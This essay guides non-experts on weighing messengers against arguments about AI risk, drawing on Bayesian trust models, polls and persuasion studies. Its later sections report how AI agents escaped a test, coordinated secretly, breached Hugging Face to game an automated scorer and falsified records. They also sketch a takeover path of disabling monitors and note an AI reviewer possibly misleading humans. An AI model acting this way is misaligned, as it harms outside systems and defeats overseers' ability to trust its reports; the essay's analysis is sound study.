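Researchers would also need to investigate a random sample of the tips that the staff rejected, because otherwise nobody would learn which of those were true. The SEC learned the truth about Madoff only because he confessed. If the staff had rejected 10,000 tips and a full investigation of 200 chosen at random found four real frauds, researchers could estimate that about 200 of the rejected tips described real frauds. With a sample that small, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 50 to 500.

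The researchers could then test the filter directly by giving one group of non-experts only the facts about each informer, a second group only the complaint with the names removed, and a third group both. Each group would have the same two hours. Comparing their verdicts with the results of the investigations would show how much knowing about the informer adds to a short look at the complaint, and how often it misleads people who would otherwise have judged the complaint correctly.

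## When people trust those who already agree with them

A speaker doesn't need to earn a good reputation with listeners who already agree with him. Suppose a council member who thinks the danger from AI is exaggerated reads a columnist who says so, and she decides that he is sensible. Because she now trusts his judgment, his column makes her surer of her view, and next week she will find him even more sensible. The same thing can happen when someone who is frightened of AI reads a frightened columnist.

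### When surprise is a fair reason for doubt

The first step of the loop, trusting a source more because it agrees with you, can be rational. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) describe a consumer who doesn't know how good a source is. If she reasons correctly, she will think better of the source when its reports match what she expected.

Suppose half the people who give the aide information are well informed and right 90% of the time, while the other half guess. She is 99% sure that the council meets on Tuesday rather than Thursday. If a man tells her it meets on Thursday, the chance that he is well informed falls from 50% to about 18%. If he says Tuesday, it rises to 64%. But if she had thought the two days equally likely, she would have learned nothing from either answer about whether he was well informed. Her opinion can help her judge a speaker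 only if she has good grounds for it, and few non-experts have good grounds for a firm opinion about AI catastrophe.

Judging sources this way also gives them a reason to say what their audience expects. Suppose readers are 70% sure of a claim and think a newspaper has a 50% chance of being well informed. They will raise that estimate to 57% if the newspaper confirms the claim and lower it to 40% if the newspaper contradicts it, even if the contradicting report is true. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, media companies therefore slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs, which can leave everyone worse off. They do this less when customers also receive independent evidence of the truth. A newsletter for people who fear AI, or who invest in it, may have the same incentive.

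### Counting the same report twice

The loop leads to error when a listener uses a report to judge the speaker, then uses that judgment to decide how much weight to give the same report. Suppose the aide thinks there is a 70% chance that a danger from AI is real, and the council member thinks there is a 30% chance. Each month, one researcher publishes new findings that the danger is real, and another publishes new findings that it isn't. Both listeners start by giving each researcher a 50% chance of being well informed (right 90% of the time) and a 50% chance of guessing.

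They should not change their minds about the danger. On average, they expect each researcher to be right 70% of the time, so the first month's warning has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and the denial has a ratio of 3/7, which cancel out. Later reports also cancel out, because each researcher always reports the opposite of the other.

Suppose instead that each woman first judges how well informed the researchers are by whether they agree with her, and then weighs their reports. The aide raises the chance that the researcher who warns is well informed to 57% and lowers the other's to 40%. She now expects the first to be right 73% of the time and the second 66%, so the warning outweighs the denial and her credence rises to 76%. The council member gives more weight to the denial, and her credence falls to 24%. If they repeat this every month, their opinions soon move much further apart.

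| Months of reports | Aide's credence in the danger | Council member's credence | Aide's trust in the one who warns | Aide's trust in the one who denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 76% | 24% | 57% | 40% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 65% | 28% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 75% | 14% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% | 84% | 4% |

(Trust here means the chance that the researcher is well informed. The council member's figures for the two researchers are the reverse of the aide's.)

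Both women have read the same eight reports. The example is a simple version of what Hsiaw and Cheng, in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call "pre-screening", the mistake of using an expert's statements to judge his credibility before using the same statements to form a belief. A careful aide could also come to think that the researcher who warns is probably well informed, and after many months she would be nearly 70% sure of it. But that only restates her original 70%, so it gives her no reason to be more worried.

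Pre-screening also makes the order of the evidence matter. Suppose two interns start undecided, at 50%. One reads three warnings from the first researcher and then three denials from the second, while the other reads the denials first. If both grade and weigh each report as the aide did, the first intern ends at 93% and the second at 7%, although the correct answer for both is 50%. The first intern is already 95% sure of the danger when she reaches the denials. After reading the first one, she sees only a 21% chance that the second researcher is well informed, so she gives the next two little weight.

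Hsiaw and Cheng likewise predict that people who encounter experts in different orders will disagree about both the facts and the experts. In another draft, they add that too little trust is hard to undo. If one person first read about AI risk in Amodei's essay and another first read about it in Jacobin, they might therefore still disagree long after each has read both pieces.

### Learning to trust a liar

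Some philosophers have defended a more careful method, in which the listener updates her trust and her belief together after each report. In a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, p is her credence in a claim, and t is how often she expects the source to be right. When the source says the claim is true, her new credence is:

(t × p) ÷ [t × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)]

She also updates her beliefs about the source's reliability. She reweights the probability of each possible level, r, in proportion to r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − p), the probability that a source that reliable would say what it said.

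Suppose an undecided listener expects a source to be right about two-thirds of the time, though she is unsure of the exact figure, and the source tells her the same lie three times. Her credence in the lie rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, then 90%. She learns nothing about the source from the first lie because she had no opinion to compare it with. But the second and third match what she now believes, so she comes to expect the source to be right three-quarters of the time.

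Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to compare ways of judging evidence of unknown quality. They describe some of the results in more detail in a later paper, *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019), and call them "disastrous". Each simulated listener received ten reports, and each condition was run 1,000 times. Listeners who adjusted their trust were about as accurate as those who always assumed that the source was right 66% of the time, and slightly less accurate when the source was usually right. Both kinds of listener did badly when the source was usually wrong.

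Adjusting trust worked somewhat better when listeners already knew how often such claims were true. Merdes (2018) similarly writes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision* that the method fails systematically in unfavorable conditions but can help people whose background knowledge is accurate enough. This fits the aide's experience with the man who got the council's meeting day wrong.

Real people seem to reason in a similar way. In experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants rated sources as more reliable when they made claims the participants expected. Some participants also became less confident in a claim after an unreliable source made it. That would be correct only if the source was wrong more often than right, and such sources are rare, as Klement argues. People who react this way to politicians they dislike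 could become less worried about AI when one of those politicians warns about it.

### How honest scientists can split

Distrust of people who disagree can divide a group even if every member is honest and competent. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulated scientists choosing between two actions, such as medical treatments. The old treatment works half the time. The new one is better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random credence that the new treatment is better, and those with a credence above 50% try it and share their results with everyone.

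The scientists are less sure of results from colleagues whose opinions differ from their own. A scientist's credence that a reported result really happened is:

1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − q)

Here d is the difference between the two scientists' credences, m is how quickly distrust grows with that difference, and q is the probability she would have given the result before anyone reported it. Suppose q is 50% and m is 2. She is certain of the result if it comes from someone with the same credence as hers, but only 60% sure of it if their credences are 40 points apart. If they are 50 or more points apart, she still gives it 50%, so the report has no effect on her. Her new credence is an average of what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it were not, weighted by how sure she is that it is real.

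When the scientists ignored their differences (m = 0), they always ended up agreeing, usually on the better treatment. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of the simulations ended in agreement on the better treatment, 10% in agreement on the worse one, and 50% in a permanent split. These percentages depend on the settings they chose, but greater distrust reliably led to more splits and more false beliefs. Mild distrust (m = 1) never caused a permanent split, but it made agreement take two or three times as long.

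One of their examples shows how a split begins. A scientist who is 60% confident in the new treatment tries it, gets a good result and becomes 88% confident. A colleague who is 30% confident sees the same result and becomes 45% confident. Both have moved toward the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 to 43 points, so the colleague will give the next result less weight.

O'Connor and Weatherall also tried a version in which scientists suspect that people with very different opinions want to mislead them, so they shift their beliefs away from whatever those people report. Splits became slightly more common, with confidence ending up above 99% on one side and below 1% on the other.

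The simulations resemble a long dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Doctors on both sides treat patients and can read the same studies. But those who doubt that the disease persists tend to regard their opponents as quacks, and their opponents think industry influences the doubters. The dispute over AI is similar in some ways, since each side accuses the other of ignorance or of having something to sell.

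However, the simulated scientists never lie, so distrusting each other can only hurt them. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge that distrust can be useful when somebody does mislead people, as the tobacco industry's research committee did. In a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner that includes a biased scientist, the others do better if they can learn to ignore him.

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to several questions and shows how opinions on different questions can become correlated. If people trust those who agree with them about other things, a council member might judge a warning about AI partly by the speaker's views on climate change, though those views are weak evidence of whether AI agents will escape human control.

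Talking to more people does not necessarily help. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated groups of 30, 60 and 90 people who received evidence about a single claim. They called a group polarized if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure the claim was true and at least one other was more than 99.9% sure it was false. This never happened when members kept their trust fixed and did not communicate. Some polarization occurred when members adjusted their trust based on agreement with their own views, and some occurred when they communicated. Doing both could cause more polarization than the sum of the separate effects, and polarization increased with group size.

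### Echo chambers and bubbles

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), distinguishes two ways a group can become closed to outside views. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear from outsiders, perhaps only because their friends and newspapers never mention them. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust outsiders before hearing them.

A council member who has read only company press releases is in a bubble, and the aide might help by giving her a good article from the other side. The same article could make things worse in an echo chamber. Suppose an investor tells her that safety researchers frighten people to get grants, and that they will soon come to her with a horror story. When a researcher does warn her, the investor seems to have been right, though his prediction would probably have come true whether or not AI was dangerous. People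 who fear AI can protect their views in the same way, by telling newcomers to expect laughter from skeptics who can't face the truth.

The scientists in O'Connor and Weatherall's model see all of one another's results, so they are not in a bubble. Their distrust grows out of their disagreement, without anyone teaching them to distrust outsiders. This suggests that a group can end up much like an echo chamber without a leader or a plan.

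### Whom the public trusts about AI

Americans seem to trust scientists more than executives on AI. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that independent scientists were the most trusted and that people did not trust chief executives. But when the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, it found that Republicans and Democrats differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, even though AI was not a polarized issue.

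Voters also did not trust either political party to handle AI adequately, according to an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters that the Washington Times (2026) reported in March. About 57% thought AI's harms outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite.

Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI have begun to diverge. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that the two parties had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, but that Democrats had since become much more negative and Republicans more positive. Axios (2026) reported that in the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year. A February survey described in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* found that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that the government could regulate AI effectively.

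Axios suggests that President Trump's support for AI may be reassuring some Republicans. If so, they are relying on the messenger, and some may trust him about AI because they agree with him about other things. But simpler explanations may account for part of the partisan gap. Trump's administration reversed earlier federal oversight of AI, so Democrats who wanted that oversight have good reason to expect less from the government. Axios also notes that young voters lean left and worry that AI will take entry-level jobs. The polls can't separate these explanations, because they don't show whether people trusted a speaker before or after they agreed with him.

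An experiment could test whether the speaker matters by giving people the same warning from different speakers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes an experiment that varied the message instead. Participants saw five headlines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. The warnings about existential risks did not distract people from immediate harms, which is evidence against one of the critics' charges. But the experiment did not test how people would have reacted to the same headlines from Amodei, Trump or an unknown professor.

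A search of PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research, found no experiment that varied who delivered a warning about AI, though one may exist elsewhere. To detect the loop, researchers would need to ask participants what they thought of both the speaker and the danger before and after hearing the warning.

### Grading the speaker separately

The loop stops if the listener judges a speaker's reliability by evidence unrelated to the claim at issue. Hahn and colleagues (2024) give the example of a new pregnancy test. Its makers check its results against who turns out to be pregnant, so a woman who uses it later does not have to judge its accuracy by whether she already thinks she is pregnant. For people who make claims about AI, the closest equivalent is their track record on other questions.

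Suppose the aide and the council member look up the two researchers' past forecasts before reading their reports. They find that the researcher who warns was right 90% of the time and the other did no better than chance. They should give the first month's warning a likelihood ratio of 9 and ignore the denial. The aide rises from 70% to 95%, and the council member rises from 30% to 79%. They still disagree, but they have moved in the same direction, and the gap between them has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 16. If the other researcher had had the better record, both women would have become less worried.

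Without a useful record, each woman can assume that both researchers are right about two-thirds of the time and stick to that figure. The aide will stay at 70% and the council member at 30%, which is at least better than 99% and 1%. Hahn and colleagues point out that even people who misjudge the quality of their evidence will eventually reach the truth if they get enough independent evidence and know which way it points. However, keeping trust fixed does not protect people from a source who habitually lies.

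People's opinions can also affect how they grade a forecaster's record. The council member may count a vague forecast as correct because she likes the forecaster, or look up only the failures of people she dislikes. To reduce this bias, the two women could agree on the grades before either learns what the researchers think about catastrophe, or ask a colleague to grade the forecasts with the names removed.

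O'Connor and Weatherall suggest asking a neutral group to review the evidence on Lyme disease, hoping that both sides would trust people whose views were closer to their own than the other side's. They also suggest that scientists could learn to doubt sources whose evidence persistently differs from everyone else's. That rule could be risky when most of the evidence comes from one source. In the dispute over leaded gasoline, scientists following it would have trusted Kehoe, whose laboratory produced most of the data, over Patterson, who was right.

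The aide can change a researcher's grade later. If she discovers that he has misquoted a report, she can lower it. If she learns only that he puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, she should leave it unchanged. But she can safely trust him less if he makes a claim she can see is false, such as that rogue AI agents have already disabled every computer in the city, when she is reading it on a computer at city hall.

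## Deciding when to open the argument

Most claims about AI are harder to check than the one about the city's computers, but many have parts that are almost as easy. The aide needs a rule for when to stop studying the messenger and look at the claim itself.

### The stopping rule

The aide should open the argument if any of these is true:

- facts about the messengers point in different directions
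- acting on a mistaken view would do serious harm
- she can quickly check an important part of the claim

Messengers often disagree. If a well-placed engineer warns of a danger and an equally well-placed skeptic denies it, a non-expert can't decide between them by their standing, and learning more about their careers will probably not help. Reading their arguments may at least show the non-expert what they disagree about.

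A council adviser should take more time over a claim when a mistake about it would do more harm. She can rely on the speaker's reputation for a passing remark in a briefing. But if the council might spend a tenth of its budget because of the claim, she should read the argument, as long as reading it could change her recommendation.

A quick check can be worth making even when a claim seems too unlikely to justify reading the argument for it. In the water-backup example, reading could change the aide's decision only if she initially gave the claim a probability between about 2.4% and 28.6%. A phone call that gave her the right answer 95% of the time could change her decision if that probability was anywhere between about 0.5% and 65%. Checks also suit a reader who knows she can fall for clever arguments, because she can confirm a date or a figure without judging the whole case.

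She could instead ask one more expert. However, Thordal-Le Quement's *The (Human) Sampler's Curses* shows that a second opinion can leave a listener worse off, even if it is free. In the paper's simplest example, a danger is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and every adviser knows which. Most advisers are honest, but some are alarmists who want the listener to do as much as possible. If she will consult only one adviser, the honest ones can tell her the exact level, while alarmists always say "high".

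Suppose a non-expert asks for a second opinion whenever an adviser says the danger is "high". An alarmist then does better by saying "medium" when the danger is low, because the non-expert will accept that answer and stop asking. She can no longer trust the word "medium", so honest advisers can tell her only whether the danger is low. If low, medium and high are one unit apart and 90% of advisers are honest, Thordal-Le Quement's formulas give her an average squared error of about 0.14 with one opinion and 0.17 with two. If only 80% are honest, her error is smaller with two opinions.

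Thordal-Le Quement acknowledges that the model is very simple. The problem arises only when advisers can adapt their answers to what the listener will do next. Someone who published a report last month could not have adapted it to the aide's plans, which gives her one more reason to read a document instead of making another call to somebody with an agenda.

### Three claims in one warning

Warnings about AI often combine a report of an event, a forecast and a policy demand. Someone might say that an AI company's agents attacked another business, that AI may therefore escape human control, and that the government must therefore stop the company from building more powerful systems. The aide should separate these claims, because the messenger matters to a different degree for each.

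At first, a non-expert depends heavily on the messenger's account of the event, because few people saw it. She depends less on any one person as records and other witnesses emerge.

The argument matters more for a forecast, because nobody has witnessed the future. A non-expert can ask what else would have to happen between the event and the predicted disaster.

The council member may need an expert to tell her whether the policy being demanded would work and what it would cost. But the expert has no special authority on how much the city's residents should give up for greater safety, and it is the council member's job to judge that.

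### Who disclosed the attack

Suppose the council member reads that OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. She asks her aide whether this is true and whether it means people are losing control of AI. The claim meets all three conditions for opening the argument: the companies have mixed motives, the stakes are high, and the main documents are free to read.

The first account came from the victim, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said that an AI agent system had broken into part of its network and reached some internal data and login credentials. The company did not yet know which AI model had powered the agents.

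Hugging Face stores other people's work and loses trust by admitting a break-in, so the aide has good reason to believe that one happened. The company had less reason to hide that AI was responsible, since a break-in by a swarm of AI agents may make it look less careless than one by an amateur hacker. When it disclosed the attack, it also advised companies to have an AI model ready that they can run on their own computers, which is the kind of model it hosts. But it had reported the attack to law enforcement and brought in outside specialists, who could have exposed a false story.

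News coverage at this stage added little independent evidence. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) relied on the company's blog post. The OECD database entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) has a summary labeled as AI-generated. The aide can find both facts in a couple of minutes, and she should still count only one source.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking abilities with some of their usual safeguards turned off, and they had escaped from the test environment. Suppose the aide had thought the agents had a 20% chance of running on OpenAI's models. If OpenAI would admit this 50% of the time when it was true and 0.1% of the time when it was not, the likelihood ratio is 500, and her estimate rises to over 99%.

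OpenAI's admission may also have been an advertisement, since it called the hacking abilities "state-of-the-art" and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. If the aide raises the chance of a false confession to 1% for this reason, her credence is still about 93%. But a false confession would also have needed the cooperation of Hugging Face, which had its own log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers, so she can reasonably return to 99%.

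OpenAI released more details over the next five weeks. On July 28 it added that the models had used exposed credentials to access four accounts on other services. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI first described the agents' secret message board at a security conference on August 5 and published a 37-page report on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports another embarrassing detail. These additions made OpenAI look worse, which is a reason to believe them. They also show that its first account was incomplete, so the aide should not treat a company's first statement as the whole story.

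### What the outside reviewers added

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved, and they also published their findings on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. People had previously thought only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

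The reviewers also corrected OpenAI's July explanation that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly looking for information about the automated scorer, to trick it into accepting those answers. They supported this with quotations from the agents' written reasoning. The blog post *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for including almost no such quotations.

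METR and Redwood took no payment for the work. They study the dangers of AI, so an alarming result brings them attention, but they also need companies to give them access again, so they have a reason to avoid offending them. Neither motive makes it likely that they made up hundreds of agents, since OpenAI had the records and could have contradicted them.

The aide can read one section of the reviewers' report to learn how their access was limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The reviewers could not run the main model themselves or search OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the report, and it removed some details of how it had trained and used that model.

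METR has said a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for having an independent investigation.

These limits matter more for some questions than for others. The reviewers saw about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, so they were well placed to describe what the agents did between July 7 and July 13. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. If the council member asks whether something similar could happen again, the aide has mainly OpenAI's word that the fixes will prevent it.

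She might summarize the evidence with rough credences like these:

| Claim | Main evidence | Her credence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's admission and the victim's records | 99% |
| Several hundred agents took part | The reviewers' analysis of OpenAI's records | 90% |
| They were mainly trying to learn about the scorer | The reviewers' reading of the agents' reasoning | 75% |

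### From the event to the larger claim

The council member's other question is about a forecast. Suppose the aide states it as "within ten years, AI systems will act against people's wishes and nobody will be able to stop them." Before the attack, she gave this a 10% chance.

She now estimates how likely an attack like this would have been by 2026. If AI is going to escape human control, the chance was perhaps 60%, since serious failures would probably come before the final one. If people will stay in control, she puts the chance at 25%, since a careless test could also produce such an attack. The likelihood ratio is 2.4, which raises her credence from 10% to about 21%.

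More proof that the attack happened, even if it took her from 99% to complete certainty, would add less than a fifth of a percentage point to the probability of the larger claim. If she has time left, she should spend it on the 25%, because people who accept the same facts disagree about that number.

Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* presents the attack as "reward hacking", in which an AI system gets a high score by a method its designers did not intend. On this view, attacking Hugging Face was just a shortcut to a better test result. Two reported findings fit this view. Wijk and colleagues report an estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University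 of Texas at Austin, and two coauthors found that the scoring gave no extra penalty for cheating.

CyberScoop also quotes OpenAI's finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used for ChatGPT. The aide should remember that OpenAI sells ChatGPT and made the measurement itself. Even if the finding is accurate, it is less reassuring about models that companies test without those settings.

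Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, takes a darker view. She was one of the reviewers but says the opinions are hers alone. She lists five things she had been wrong about before the investigation. For example, she had not expected so many separate agents to cooperate, some to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or the agents to try so hard to falsify records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, although the ones the reviewers noticed were small and obvious tests.

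Cotra writes that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. She is describing how far AI has moved toward a takeover, not the chance that one will happen. She thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. For that to become a takeover, the agents would have to recruit newer models, disable the systems meant to catch them, and gain control of the company while it handed them more and more of its work. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same AI systems.

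The attack is mainly evidence about the start of that path. It shows that agents can cooperate without permission and break into real systems, but not that they could stay hidden for months from people looking for them. Greenblatt, another of the reviewers, reports in a shorter summary with the same title (2026) that the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive humans. Cotra answers that they could easily have done so if their goal had been to fool people rather than a scorer.

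A reader who thinks bad testing explains nearly everything might say the attack was 50% likely even if people will stay in control. Her credence would then rise only from 10% to 12%. Someone as surprised as Cotra might put that chance at 5%, which would raise the same starting credence to 57%. The aide has no good way to choose an exact figure, but she can tell her employer that the disagreement is about how likely the attack was if people will stay in control.

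The event alone cannot settle what to do. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR agree about what happened, but each recommends something that it provides. Hugging Face advised companies to prepare models they could run themselves, OpenAI encouraged them to apply for access to its models, and METR called for independent investigations.

The council may not need the larger forecast. Financiarul, summarizing a Fortune article, mentions more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading companies escaped their test environments and attacked outsiders, including US government websites. If such agents could reach the city's water system, the manual backup might be worth buying even if people always regained control within a week. The city's computer staff could also follow Hugging Face's advice to its users to replace their access credentials, which takes so little time that they don't need to read anything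 else first.

### What happens when non-experts read the arguments

In this case the aide examined documents about an event. The general argument that AI could destroy humanity is harder to examine, and two studies show how ordinary readers and listeners respond to it.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey of AI researchers, also tested arguments on the American public. In the main round, about 500 people estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate. About 65% did not change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

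An earlier round had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of its 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. The group was small, but the result suggests that the material shown with an argument can influence readers as much as the argument itself.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy that claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It did little to raise people's estimates of the chance of disaster, yet they rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they agreed that AI will make music. The aide should therefore ask how far an argument supports its conclusion, not just whether it sounds convincing.

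The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, probably because it put the typical expert's estimate at around 5%. Many participants had started higher, so a reader who trusted the experts had reason to lower their estimate. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore experts.

A longer encounter produced a larger change in views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers a Harvard event held in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

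The median estimate of catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. The increase looks large because people had to choose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the midpoint of one to the midpoint of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. They may have had the most to learn, or they may have been the least able to spot weaknesses in what they heard.

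The audience was self-selected and may have felt pressure to agree with a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study, so the speaker helped measure his own success. That is a reason to read the results with care, though they published the modest change in the mean as well as the larger change in the median.

Neither study shows whether people became more accurate, because nobody knows the right answer. If the true chance of catastrophe is 5%, the Harvard audience moved further from it, and if it is 90%, they moved closer. So a change in the aide's own opinion doesn't prove that she has learned something. She can write down her estimate before reading the argument, and read the best reply before changing that estimate.

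### Asking an AI system to check

An AI system could read the reviewers' 91-page report for the aide in less than a minute. If the system is accurate, checking takes so little time that she should open far more arguments than she otherwise could. But the company that makes the system may have a stake in the answer. For example, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and its competitor Anthropic makes Claude, so neither system is an obvious choice to judge an incident at OpenAI.

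AI systems can also be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In written conversations about British policy, AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Among people who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

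The advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The aide can therefore ask for short answers that make one point at a time, though the coached debaters were persuasive too. The researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, so she may face less pressure if she asks only for a summary.

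People are poor at noticing when an AI adviser is unreliable, at least if nobody tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one.

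When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable assistant and 48% for the unreliable one. Jones and colleagues do not treat that gap as a real difference, but participants clearly had not learned to distrust the unreliable assistant. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

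The aide cannot get timely feedback on judgments about extinction, but she can on smaller questions. She might ask the system how many days the reviewers spent at OpenAI and where they say so, then check that passage. A few correct answers would justify trusting it to find passages in a long document, but not to judge whether AI will escape human control.

She could also ask it to argue both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific topics. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a short debate between two copies of an AI model. A single AI arguing for one answer did not help, even though people could question it. Accuracy in that case went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

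This favors asking for a debate, but the gain is less impressive than it looks. The people who read debates began below 50%, so guessing at random would also have improved their accuracy. Judging from the percentages, there seem to have been 92 of them, and in a group that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Even if the figure is right, a verdict from such a reader has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. The debates also concerned questions with known answers, unlike the forecast the aide has to judge.

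The outside reviewers had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. They could not read all the agents' transcripts in six days, so they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyze them. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and Wijk and colleagues found errors in it that they had missed for some time. It also often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand but had to take much of the analysis on trust.
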